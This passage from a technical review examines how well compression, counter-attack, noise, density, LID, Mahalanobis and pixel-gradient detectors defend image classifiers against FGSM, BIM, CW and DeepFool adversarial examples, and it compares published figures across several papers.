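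How the two attacks rank also depends on the transformation. Aldahdooh and colleagues retested feature squeezing, also with equal budgets, and found BIM harder to detect than FGSM. Mild filters may leave BIM's fine adjustments largely intact, while a camera shifts, blurs and recolours the whole picture.

### Compression against different attacks

In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) tested JPEG compression at many quality settings on CIFAR-10 and images of German traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's success rate dropped steeply even at quality 100, the lightest compression, while FGSM's fell much less. They noted that JPEG reduces colour resolution even at this setting, and suggested that DeepFool might change colour more than brightness. A simpler reason is that DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, so almost any disturbance to the image can undo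 the attack.

Their next paper, *SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018), gives exact figures for FGSM and BIM attacks, both with ε = 4, on a ResNet-v2 50 network using all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. The table shows the percentage of pictures classified correctly. Its last row is their full defence, which compresses each block at a random quality and takes a vote among four networks retrained on compressed pictures.

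| Defence | No attack | CW (L2 version) | DeepFool | BIM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 10.3 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 75.0 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 44.0 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 74.2 | 73.9 | 73.9 | 57.9 | 46.7 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 62.4 | 55.8 |
| SHIELD | 72.1 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 65.6 | 59.3 |

Of the attacks tested, FGSM reduced accuracy the least on the undefended network but the most on every defended one. JPEG compression at quality 80 recovered 97% of the accuracy lost to CW and DeepFool, 74% of that lost to BIM and 49% of that lost to FGSM. This is among the strongest evidence that compression works poorly against FGSM, because the test was large and used the same network for all the attacks.

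Perturbation size helps explain the order. Measured by L2 norm relative to the image's own norm, FGSM's perturbations were about 24 times as large as CW's and 30 times as large as DeepFool's. CW's confidence setting was zero, so like DeepFool it stopped close to the decision boundary. But BIM's perturbations were only 11% smaller than FGSM's, and compression recovered much more of the loss from BIM. Size probably explains little of that gap, and co-adaptation is a plausible cause.

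*The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel, 2018) reports a harder test of compression, using attacks on Inception v3 with 1,000 ImageNet pictures. JPEG2000 is a later format that uses wavelets, which are short localised waves, and needs no 8×8 blocks. The study set compression strength by how much the compressed picture differed from the attacked one, measured in decibels (dB). A setting of 31 dB corresponds to a typical change of about 7 grey levels per value, and 25 dB to about 14.

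| Compression | FGSM, ε = 5 | FGSM, ε = 10 | FGSM, ε = 20 | BIM, ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 24.4% | 26.6% | 1.6% |
| JPEG, 31 dB | 36.9% | 26.0% | 28.3% | 3.1% |
| JPEG, 25 dB | 49.9% | 45.7% | 31.7% | 45.2% |
| JPEG2000, maximum | 63.4% | 52.3% | 42.8% | 51.1% |

The decibel figures explain much of this pattern. To remove an FGSM perturbation completely, compression must change every value in the picture by about ε. At 31 dB it changes the picture by only 7 grey levels, which is enough for ε = 5 but not for 10 or 20. At 25 dB it changes the picture by 14 levels, and accuracy rises sharply at ε = 10 but still hardly moves at ε = 20. Aydemir and colleagues gave a similar explanation, that compression to a fixed similarity tends to preserve the adversarial noise along with the picture.

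Light compression left the BIM attack nearly intact, but maximum JPEG2000 compression raised accuracy on BIM images by 49.5 percentage points, compared with 27.9 for FGSM at ε = 10 and 16.2 at ε = 20. This may also reconcile the camera experiment with the retest of feature squeezing. At a large perturbation budget, a gentle filter barely affects BIM, but a harsh filter undoes more of BIM's damage than FGSM's.

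### Learned codecs

Learned codecs are newer compression programs that use neural networks to turn a picture into a compact code and rebuild it. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) compared JPEG at quality 25 with two learned codecs on pictures from Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. ELIC aims for efficient compression, while HiFiC is trained to produce realistic detail. Each used less than a fifth as much data per pixel as JPEG.

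The table gives the accuracy of a Vision Transformer at ε = 8. BIM and PGD took ten steps each.

| Codec | No attack | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 83.1% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| JPEG | 99.8% | 88.5% | 56.5% | 64.6% |
| ELIC | 99.2% | 96.5% | 96.8% | 97.1% |
| HiFiC | 99.5% | 97.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Compression recovered a smaller share of the accuracy lost to FGSM than of that lost to the iterative attacks, BIM and PGD. JPEG recovered 32% of the loss to FGSM, 56% of the loss to BIM and 64% of the loss to PGD. The learned codecs left little of FGSM's damage, with ELIC recovering 80% of the loss and HiFiC 85%, but both recovered at least 97% of the loss to each iterative attack. Because FGSM was a weak attack here, a defended network's raw accuracy could give the impression that compression works especially well against it.

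The gap between JPEG's effect on FGSM and on BIM also depends on the perturbation budget. At ε = 2, JPEG recovered 76% of the accuracy lost to FGSM and 97% of the accuracy lost to BIM. At ε = 12, it recovered 26% for each. At ε = 8, BIM was still the more effective attack after JPEG, leaving the network wrong on 43.5% of pictures, compared with 11.5% for FGSM. In *SHIELD*, where FGSM had cut the undefended network's accuracy to 18.4%, FGSM was the more effective attack at every JPEG quality tested.

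Räber and colleagues also varied JPEG's quality, though only for BIM. With the transformer at ε = 8, accuracy was 3.0% at quality 75, 56.1% at quality 25 and 92.5% at quality 10. On a ResNet-50, it was 82.4% at quality 75. How well JPEG works can therefore depend heavily on the quality setting and the network.

### When compression works well against FGSM

The most favourable results come from networks retrained on compressed pictures. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas attacked CIFAR-10 pictures with FGSM at ε = 0.02 on the 0–1 scale, or about 5 grey levels. An ordinary ResNet-18 classified 62.72% of them correctly, while a copy retrained on JPEG2000 pictures classified 81.59% correctly after compression. Accuracy rose from 53.92% to 71.82% on CIFAR-100 and from 51.65% to 67.44% on a 50-class set of ImageNet pictures.

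The paper gives two figures for the ordinary network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so it is uncertain how much of the lost accuracy the defence recovered. The share is 82% using the 85.63% in the paper's table, or 66% using the 91.39% in its text.

The 2017 paper by Das and colleagues reports an even better result at the same budget. They retrained nine networks at different quality settings and had each one vote on nine compressed versions of every picture. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures attacked with FGSM rose from 28.97% to 79.57%, recovering 94% of the lost accuracy. On the traffic signs, they used a budget four times as large, 0.08, and recovered only 57%. Against DeepFool, they recovered over 99% on CIFAR-10 and 79% on the traffic signs, so FGSM was still harder to undo.

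Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in the perturbation budget ε, the JPEG quality setting and whether the network was retrained. Compression at quality 75 recovered 71% of the accuracy OverFeat lost at ε = 1, but 16% at ε = 10. In *SHIELD*, with ε fixed at 4, lowering the quality from 80 to 20 raised the recovery from 49% to 65%, and the full defence with retrained networks raised it to 71%. Retraining helps because a network trained on compressed images makes fewer mistakes on them, so the defender can compress harder.

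Retraining also changes the network's parameters, and the attacker in these tests computed the perturbation on the old ones, so part of the gain may come from using a different network. Das and colleagues found in *SHIELD* that at quality 100, Inception-v4 correctly classified 71.0% of FGSM pictures made on the ResNet, compared with 44.0% for the ResNet itself. Inception-v4 is about five percentage points more accurate on clean pictures, much less than this 27-point gap. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas did not report testing the retrained network on uncompressed FGSM pictures, which they would have needed to do to isolate the effect of compression.

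### A detector that compares two networks

Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas built a detector from their two networks. The ordinary network receives the original picture, and the retrained one receives the compressed copy. On a clean picture, their outputs should show about the same resemblance to each class. On an adversarial picture, compression pulls the second network's response back towards the true class, so the two outputs should differ.

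The comparison uses the layer just before the final output. Before deployment, the program records how responses vary across groups of clean pictures from each class and stores the results as a histogram for that class. When a new picture arrives, the program makes several copies with random noise added and measures how far their responses are from each class's histogram. Each network produces a list of distances, one per class, and the detector's score is the Euclidean distance between the two lists.

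With a threshold of 5 on CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 100% of FGSM examples. It also flagged 100% of them on the other two data sets, and at least 97% of examples from every other attack in the paper. These rates cover all attacked pictures, including the 62.72% of CIFAR-10 pictures that FGSM failed to get mislabeled. The detector therefore responded to the perturbation even when the ordinary network's label was right. Feature squeezing, which compares only the final probabilities of one network, seldom responds to these failed attacks.

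This result is a clear counterexample to the idea that every compression-based detector struggles with FGSM, but the perfect score should be read with some caution. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas chose the threshold so that all clean pictures fell below it, and they describe no separate set of clean pictures for measuring false alarms. The attacks they list are standard ones that don't take the detector into account. They also don't test the parts separately, so it is unclear whether the compression, the second network or the comparison of internal responses is responsible for the result.

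### Attackers who allow for compression

JPEG's rounding step has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which blocks an ordinary gradient attack on the whole system. An attacker can avoid this by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation, or by ignoring it when computing the gradient. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a network protected by JPEG was 65.68% accurate under PGD that ignored the compression and 8.72% accurate under PGD that included it. Liu and colleagues found that an adaptive attack reduced accuracy to zero at quality 75, though 45% of pictures withstood the attack at quality 10.

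A one-step attack can also account for compression. When Räber and colleagues passed FGSM's gradient through ELIC, the transformer's accuracy at ε = 8 fell from 96.5% to 73.8%. The same change to BIM lowered it from 96.8% to 19.6%, so accounting for compression helped the iterative attack far more.

Compressing a picture before the attack but not after it may help the attacker. Evans and colleagues argue that compression shrinks the space in which the classifier makes its decisions, so the same perturbation does more damage. They describe the perturbation budgets as identical across settings, but they list defaults of 0.01 for ordinary FGSM and 0.02 for FGSM after JPEG. Any comparison that used those defaults would exaggerate the effect.

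### The cost on clean pictures

Heavy compression removes details that a classifier needs, while light compression often leaves the perturbation in place, according to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). The loss of accuracy depends on how difficult the task is. All the figures below are accuracies on clean pictures, for networks that had not been retrained.

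| Test | No compression | Quality 75 or 80 | Quality 20 to 25 | Quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 50, ImageNet (Das and colleagues) | 75.6% | 74.2% | 67.7% | not reported |
| Inception v3, ImageNet (Liu and colleagues) | 78% | 74% | 68% | 61% |
| Inception v3, 1,000 competition pictures (Shaham and colleagues) | 95.6% | not reported | 88.3% | not reported |
| ResNet-50, ten easy classes (Räber and colleagues) | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.5% |

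On the full ImageNet task, a compression setting strong enough to remove much of an FGSM perturbation lowers accuracy on clean pictures by eight to ten percentage points. Retraining reduces this loss. The full *SHIELD* defence lost 3.5 points, and the voting networks in the 2017 paper lost nothing on CIFAR-10. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas's retrained network lost 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 on the ImageNet pictures. Their detector avoids this loss if the ordinary network supplies the label and the retrained one is used only to help decide whether to trust that label.

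## Detectors that measure distance from the boundary or from normal data

A defender who runs the classifier can compute its gradients and use them to estimate a picture's distance from the decision boundary, information that squeezing and compression don't use. Minimum-distortion attacks leave their pictures right beside the boundary, so an unusually short distance suggests tampering. Other detectors measure how far the network's internal response to a picture is from its responses to clean pictures. FGSM often moves a picture well past the boundary, which should help it evade tests of boundary distance but may make it easier to detect by looking for unusual responses.

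### Attacking the picture a second time

*Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (Rottmann, Maag and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that runs the CW attack on each incoming picture until the label changes, then flags the picture if the attack altered it by less than a threshold amount. Suppose a typical clean picture needs a change with an L2 size of 0.2 before its label changes. If a new picture needs only 0.002, somebody has probably already pushed it to the boundary.

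Rottmann and colleagues proved that this works perfectly against CW in the limit, under certain assumptions. The L2 version of CW looks for the picture x that minimises

‖x − x₀‖² + a · f(x)

Here x₀ is the original picture and a is a large positive weight. The penalty f(x) is the amount by which the original class's logit exceeds the highest other logit, or zero if it doesn't. While the original class leads, the penalty pushes the picture towards the boundary. Past the boundary the penalty is zero, so the distance term pulls the picture back towards x₀. A successful attack therefore converges to a point x* on the boundary.

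The rest of the proof shows that a second attack stays near x*. Suppose the first attack stopped within a distance r of x*. A ReLU network is linear within small regions, and the proof assumes that the ball of radius 3r around x* lies entirely within the regions that meet at x*. When the second attack is between 2r and 3r from x*, both parts of its objective move it closer. The distance term pulls it towards its starting point, which is within r of x*, and moving towards x* also lowers the penalty. If the steps are small enough, the attack can't cross this shell in one step, so it stays within 3r of x* and therefore within 4r of its starting point.

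Running the first attack for longer shrinks r towards zero, and the second change shrinks with it. Clean pictures stay at a positive distance from the boundary, so the two sets of scores separate and the AUROC approaches 1.

In experiments with 1,000 steps per attack, the AUROC was 0.991 on CIFAR-10 and 0.960 on ImageNet when both attacks were the L2 version of CW. Across all combinations of the L0, L2 and L∞ versions, the AUROC ranged from 0.892 to 0.997. With one threshold on CIFAR-10, the L2 test flagged 96.3% of 5,000 attacked pictures and 4.2% of 5,000 clean ones.

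### Why the proof does not cover FGSM

Rottmann and colleagues remark that counter-attack tests catch strong attacks much more reliably than weak ones. They call an attack strong if it reliably fools the network with very small changes. In *Detection by Attack*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a related detector that passes the results of a second attack to a small neural network. They also found CW easier to detect than less thorough attacks, according to Rottmann and colleagues.

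The proof depends on the term that pulls a picture back once its label has changed, and FGSM has no such term. Suppose changing every value by s is enough to reach the boundary, but FGSM has a larger budget ε. It changes every value by the full ε, overshooting the boundary by ε − s. If the boundary is flat near the picture, the clean picture's distance from it is proportional to s and the attacked picture's distance is proportional to ε − s, so the attacked picture is closer only if s is more than half of ε.

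With ε = 0.016, a picture that needed only s = 0.005 to cross the boundary ends up 2.2 times as far from it as it began. In a counter-attack test, it would look like an unusually secure clean picture. This happens more often with a larger ε.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, estimated the actual distances with CLEVER, which samples gradients around a picture to estimate the smallest change that would alter its label. The averages below are for the first 100 test pictures in each collection.

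| Pictures | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.557 | 0.385 |
| FGSM | 0.109 | 0.274 |
| BIM | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| JSMA | 0.055 | 0.013 |
| CW | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |

On CIFAR-10, FGSM examples were on average 71% as far from the boundary as clean pictures, and the uncertainty ranges of the two averages overlap widely. CW examples were 770 times closer to the boundary than clean pictures. A test based on distance should therefore separate CW examples from clean pictures almost perfectly, but FGSM examples poorly. On MNIST, FGSM examples were 33 times closer to the boundary than clean pictures, so the same test should work well on them. Clean digits start so far from the boundary that FGSM's perturbation may barely carry them across it.

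### Counting the steps of a second attack

Untargeted CLEVER took over 1,000 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture, so Zhao and colleagues used a faster measure for their detector. They ran an iterative attack on each picture and counted the steps it needed to change the label. FGSM was unsuitable for this because it always takes one step. The table gives the AUROC when they counted BIM steps. Zhao and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 networks, and a dash marks an attack they did not run on that network.

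| First attack | CIFAR-10, weaker network | CIFAR-10, better network | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.712 | 0.899 | 0.976 |
| BIM | 0.864 | – | – |
| JSMA | 0.955 | 0.989 | 0.981 |
| DeepFool | – | 0.990 | 0.979 |
| CW | 0.998 | 0.918 | 0.973 |

FGSM had the lowest AUROC on both CIFAR-10 networks, though the gap to CW was small on the more accurate one. On ImageNet, CW was slightly harder to detect than FGSM. Zhao and colleagues attribute FGSM's AUROC of 0.712 on the weaker CIFAR-10 network to that network's low accuracy, since it classified only 80.3% of test pictures correctly. Clean pictures are also easy to attack on this network, so their step counts resemble those of FGSM examples.

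Even on the better CIFAR-10 network, the BIM test gave many false alarms. With a threshold of 35 steps, it flagged 93.0% of adversarial examples but could also flag as many as 26% of clean images. The 93.0% figure is an average over several attacks, so the rate for FGSM alone may be lower.

Another experiment shows that the distance past the boundary matters more than which attack is used. Zhao and colleagues raised CW's confidence setting, which controls the logit margin by which the wrong class must lead. These are their averages for 100 CIFAR-10 images.

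| Confidence setting | Estimated distance to boundary | Steps needed | L2 size of the first change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0 | 1.4 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 17.3 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 34.4 | 0.99 |

A counter-attack needs about 25 times as many steps on a CW example farther past the boundary as on one at the boundary, which makes the farther example harder to distinguish from a clean picture. An attacker who knows about the test can weaken it by making such examples, but they require a larger perturbation.

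Zhao and colleagues addressed this by adding MagNet's autoencoder, which is better at catching large changes. On MNIST, the autoencoder missed about 21% of CW examples at a setting of 0 and none at 20. The step count missed none up to a setting of 15 and about 3% at 20. Used together, they missed none. FGSM's perturbations are large and move the image far past the boundary, so the pair should detect them too, but this experiment tested only CW.

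### When the first attack stops

Some counter-attack results for FGSM look much better than expected from the distances. Worzyk and Kramer (2018) first proposed the counter-attack test in *Properties of adv−1*, and they included FGSM. They made 1,000 adversarial pictures with each of five attacks, attacked each picture again, and recorded the size of the second change and whether the correct label returned. When FGSM was the second attack, the second change was smaller on average than the change a clean picture needed. This held for all five first attacks on CIFAR-10 and for all except BIM on MNIST.

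These results compare averages rather than detection rates, and two groups can have clearly different averages even when many individual pictures have overlapping values. Worzyk and Kramer also changed FGSM by raising ε gradually until the label changed. Their FGSM examples therefore stopped just past the boundary along the FGSM direction, while ordinary FGSM uses the whole perturbation budget.

The same change explains why Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, could restore the correct labels of nearly all FGSM examples. They attacked each adversarial picture again until its label changed, then took the new label as the answer. They made their examples with the default settings of Foolbox, a software library that tunes attacks to find small successful changes. According to Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, the library's version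 of FGSM increases the step until the model misclassifies the picture.

The table gives the share of MNIST examples that returned to the correct class when FGSM was the second attack.

| First attack | Worzyk and Kramer | Morimoto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, raised until it succeeds | 97.4% | 99.9% |
| BIM | 22.1% | 99.9% |
| CW | 99.6% | 100% |
| JSMA | 74.2% | 99.3% |

The results for BIM differ most. Worzyk and Kramer ran it with standard settings, which don't stop the attack when the label changes, while Foolbox searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The two papers also used different networks, but the stopping rule is the most likely reason for such a large gap. On CIFAR-10, only 0.26% of Worzyk and Kramer's BIM examples returned to the correct class, averaged over all the second attacks, as one would expect if BIM goes deep into the wrong class when it isn't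 stopped early.

Morimoto and colleagues restored 99.2% of FGSM examples on CIFAR-10 by attacking them a second time. The original perturbations had an average L2 size of 1.139, and the second attack's changes averaged 0.006, about 0.5% as large. So an FGSM perturbation can be large and still end just past the boundary, if the attacker stops soon after crossing it. Even so, the FGSM examples lay further past the boundary than CW examples did. When BIM was the second attack, it needed a change about nine times as large for FGSM examples as for CW examples.

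FGSM was much harder to undo when Morimoto and colleagues aimed it at a particular wrong class. The columns below give the target class's rank in the network's prediction for the clean CIFAR-10 image, where the correct class ranks first.

| First attack | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.7% | 27.0% | 15.2% | 12.2% |
| BIM | 99.7% | 100% | 90.8% | 85.6% |
| CW | 99.7% | 94.5% | 91.5% | 87.7% |

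FGSM needed a perturbation with an average L2 size of 9.2 to reach the fifth-ranked class, compared with 0.27 for CW. If the change is spread evenly, 9.2 is about 0.17 per value, or 42 grey levels out of 255, which people would easily notice. FGSM follows one straight line, so it can pass through other classes before it reaches its target. A second attack may then push the image into one of those classes instead of the correct one.

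A detector can catch an attack even when the second change doesn't restore the correct label. When Rottmann and colleagues aimed CW at a chosen class on CIFAR-10, the share of pictures that returned to the correct class fell from 99.94% to 73.32%. Yet the targeted examples were slightly easier to detect, because the second change was still very small.

### Random noise

A program can also use random noise to test whether a picture lies near the boundary, which takes less computation. It adds noise to several copies of the picture and checks how much the predictions vary. Rottmann and colleagues describe the counter-attack as a special case of this test, in which the attack uses a chosen direction instead of random ones.

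Adding noise should help detect CW examples but not FGSM examples. Suppose the program adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every pixel value. The picture's movement straight towards a flat boundary then also has a standard deviation of 0.05, however many pixels there are. If we treat the average CIFAR-10 distances estimated by Zhao and colleagues as L2 distances, the noise would change the label of a CW example about 50% of the time and that of a BIM example about 26% of the time. An FGSM example at the average distance of 0.274 is more than five standard deviations from the boundary, so its label, like a clean picture's, would almost never change.

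The boundary isn't flat, and individual FGSM examples may lie much closer to it than the average. Still, published results follow the same order. In a comparison table by Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas, a random-noise detector by Huang and colleagues (2019) scores 77.2% for FGSM on CIFAR-10 and between 96.4% and 99.8% for PGD, DeepFool, CW and JSMA. The high score for PGD doesn't fit the calculation, or Kalita and Singh's results at large budgets, unless that version of PGD used a small budget or stopped early.

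A detector can also alter the network instead of the picture. One of the methods Zhao and colleagues used for comparison makes many slightly altered copies of the network and counts how often their labels differ. On CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 0.862 for FGSM, 0.906 for CW, 0.961 for DeepFool and 0.968 for JSMA. On MNIST, its AUROC was slightly higher for FGSM (0.962) than for CW (0.958).

Adding noise to an image can reveal an attack even when the predicted label does not change. The test in *The Odds are Odd* measures how the class scores shift under noise and compares the shifts with those of clean images. Rottmann and colleagues quote its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 96.1% for PGD and 91.6% for CW, so pushing an image deeper into the wrong class does not always help the attacker avoid detection.

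Hu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, also looked for pictures that are either too close to the decision boundary or too far from it. They observe that nearly every natural picture has misclassified regions close by, which a gradient search finds easily but random noise rarely hits. If an attacker leaves a picture beside the boundary, random noise should change its label too often. If the attacker pushes it further, a gradient search should need unusually many steps to change the label again. A detector that checks for both signs could catch an FGSM example because it is too far from the boundary, whereas the ordinary counter-attack test would let it pass.

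### Kernel density and dropout uncertainty

Feinman and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, proposed two scores that don't require a second attack. The kernel density score compares a picture with the training pictures of its predicted class. It uses the response of the network's last hidden layer, which is a list of numbers summarising what the network has extracted from the picture. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe the score as an average over the n training pictures of that class:

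K(x) = (1/n) · Σ exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²)

Here h(x) is the response to the new picture, h(s) is the response to a training picture s, and σ sets how quickly a training picture's contribution fades with distance. The detector flags pictures with a low density. Suppose σ is 1 and there are three training pictures. If the new response lies at distances 1, 1 and 2 from the training responses, the density is about 0.25. At distances 2, 2 and 3, it is about 0.01.

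The dropout score measures how much the prediction depends on individual parts of the network. The program runs the same picture through the network many times, and dropout switches off a random selection of units each time. The score is the sum of the variances of the class probabilities across these runs.

For example, suppose two runs give a picture the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7). The squared lengths are 0.82 and 0.58, with an average of 0.70. The average prediction is (0.6, 0.4), whose squared length is 0.52. The uncertainty is the difference, 0.18. If both runs had given the same probabilities, the uncertainty would be zero.

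Using the dropout score with 30 runs and a threshold of 0.02, Carlini and Wagner detected 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples on MNIST, with less than 1% false positives. They detected 75% of CW examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. FGSM was therefore easier to detect than CW on MNIST, but the CIFAR-10 test did not include FGSM.

Kernel density worked against CW on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than their originals and so looked more normal to the detector. Carlini and Wagner also evaded the detector on MNIST by adding a penalty for low density to CW, which raised the average L2 size of the perturbation from 2.05 to 3.81.

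### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues (2018) proposed another way to use distances between internal responses, called local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). LID estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius takes in about four times as many points, so the dimension is 2, while in ordinary space it takes in about eight times as many, so the dimension is 3.

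To estimate the LID of a picture, the program finds the k clean pictures whose responses lie closest to it, at distances r₁ up to r_k, and computes

LID = −1 / [(1/k) · Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k)]

If the three nearest distances are 0.5, 0.8 and 1, the estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is 3.3. If they are 0.90, 0.95 and 1, it is 19.2, because nearly equal distances place many neighbours within a thin shell. Ma and colleagues argued that adversarial images leave the surface on which clean data lie and enter regions with more directions to move in, so their LID should be higher. Their detector estimates LID at several layers and combines the results with a classifier trained on attack examples.

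Zhao and colleagues reran kernel density and LID on the networks and attacks supplied with the original software. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Attack | Density, MNIST | Density, CIFAR-10 | LID, MNIST | LID, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.827 | 0.702 | 0.916 | 0.789 |
| BIM | 0.979 | 0.826 | 0.970 | 0.850 |
| JSMA | 0.986 | 0.842 | 0.966 | 0.948 |
| CW | 0.979 | 0.922 | 0.950 | 0.980 |

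FGSM is the hardest attack to detect in every column. On CIFAR-10, LID still detected it better than counting BIM's steps did, which gave 0.712 on the same network. BIM's average distance to the boundary was only 0.033 on this network, which suggests that the attack stopped soon after the label changed. The BIM results may not apply to a version that runs to its last step, which could produce quite different internal responses.

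The low score for FGSM is surprising if one expects a larger perturbation to produce a less normal response. This weaker network may give scattered responses to clean pictures, so that FGSM examples don't stand out. But on Pang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, density detected FGSM almost perfectly, and better than it detected CW. Carlini and Wagner failed to detect CW on a third network, which had 91.5% accuracy on clean pictures.

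Results for one network therefore can't settle whether density detects FGSM. *Trace and Detect Adversarial Attacks on CNNs using Feature Response Maps* (2022) lists an AUROC between the extremes, 0.890, for FGSM on the house numbers of SVHN, with a detector that apparently combines Feinman and colleagues' two scores.

### Mahalanobis distance

Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed a detector that allows for the way clean responses normally vary. It compares the response h of a layer with the average response μ for each class, using the squared Mahalanobis distance:

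(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The matrix Σ describes how much each unit varies on clean pictures and which units vary together. Dividing by Σ gives more weight to deviations in units that normally vary little. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A deviation of 1 in the first unit adds 1 to the squared distance, while the same deviation in the second adds 100. The detector measures the distance to the nearest class at each layer, then takes a weighted sum of these distances.

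The CIFAR-10 figures below come from the comparison table by Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas. The nearest-neighbour detector of Cohen and colleagues (2020) checks whether the training pictures that most influenced a prediction also produce internal responses similar to those of the picture being classified.

| Attack | Random noise | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 77.2 | 87.75 | 99.94 |
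| PGD | 96.4 | 99.34 | – |
| DeepFool | 99.8 | 97.98 | 83.41 |
| CW | 98.7 | 98.98 | 87.31 |
| JSMA | 98.4 | 98.95 | – |

The table lists these figures with detection rates, but Lee and colleagues' results are AUROC values multiplied by 100. The table's feature-squeezing figure is also misquoted, which makes the other entries weaker evidence than the original papers.

DeepFool has the highest score with the random-noise detector and the lowest with the Mahalanobis detector, while FGSM has the reverse. This fits Xu and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10, where FGSM's perturbations had a much larger L2 size than those of DeepFool or the L2 version of CW. A larger change can push a picture further from the boundary, which makes the noise detector less effective, and can also produce a more unusual response in the network, which the Mahalanobis detector measures.

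Another possible explanation is the training data. The averages and the matrix Σ come from clean pictures alone, but Lee and colleagues set the layer weights by training a simple classifier on clean and adversarial pictures. In one set-up, they trained it on the same attack they tested. In the other, they trained it on FGSM and tested it on other attacks as well. In both, the detector had learned from FGSM examples before they tested it on FGSM. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas list the method as one that needs no knowledge of the attack, which is true of the distances but not of the weights.

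A researcher could find out how much the training contributes by fitting the detector's weights on DeepFool or CW examples and then testing it on FGSM. If the AUROC stayed near 0.999, the size of FGSM's perturbation would be a better explanation than the training.

The dataset can matter as much as the detector. On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour detector scored lower on FGSM than on any other attack in the table above. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, its score for FGSM barely changed, at 87.23, but its scores for PGD, DeepFool and JSMA fell to between 78.82 and 81.87, making FGSM easier to detect than those three.

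## Detectors for which FGSM is easy to catch

The Mahalanobis detector and the paired-network compression detector caught nearly every FGSM example by looking for unusual internal responses. A simpler detector can look for the perturbation in the pixels, without using the classifier. FGSM is poorly suited to evading such a detector because it changes nearly every value by the full ε. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis*, call FGSM a mild attack that existing detectors handle reasonably well, and DeepFool a stronger one that they handle less well. That ranking doesn't hold for feature squeezing, but it does for many detectors that measure noise.

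### The trace in the pixels

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and large jumps occur mainly at the edges of objects. FGSM raises some pixels by ε and lowers others by ε, so two neighbours often change in opposite directions. This adds small jumps all over the picture, including in smooth areas such as a clear sky.

Suppose four neighbouring pixels lie in a smooth area, ε is 0.03, and FGSM chooses the signs +, −, −, +.

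| | Pixel values | Jumps between neighbours | Sum of squared jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| After FGSM | 0.53, 0.48, 0.49, 0.56 | −0.05, 0.01, 0.07 | 0.0075 |

The sum of squared jumps is now 25 times as large, while the sum of squared pixel values has risen only from 1.061 to 1.065.

If the signs of neighbouring pixels are independent, they agree half the time and leave the jump between the pixels unchanged. The other half of the time, they change it by 2ε. The average squared change is ½ × (2ε)² = 2ε², which FGSM adds to the picture's existing squared jumps. This addition is easy to see in a smooth area, but the texture of gravel or grass can hide it.

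Minimum-distortion attacks add much less. In Xu and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10, the sum of FGSM's squared changes was more than 13 times DeepFool's.

### Measuring the noise with one number

Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, turns this idea into a detector with a single score. "Gradient" here means the change in brightness from one pixel to the next, and has nothing to do with the gradient of the loss. The score is

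T(x) = (Gu)ᵀ P (Gu) / Σ xᵢⱼ²

Here u is the greyscale picture written as one long list, with the border pixels repeated once around the outside. The matrix G estimates the brightness gradient at each point, and P holds positive weights. The numerator is a weighted sum of squared gradients, and the denominator is the sum of squared pixel values. Multiplying every pixel by the same number leaves T unchanged, so a picture doesn't score higher merely for being brighter.

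The "mimetic" in the title refers to the formulas in G, which are as accurate in order at the border of the picture as in the interior, so the border doesn't raise the score. The order, k, can be 2, 4, 6 or 8, and higher orders estimate fine detail more faithfully. The program flags a picture if T exceeds a threshold chosen from clean pictures. It needs no adversarial examples or access to the classifier, and its running time grows linearly with the number of pixels.

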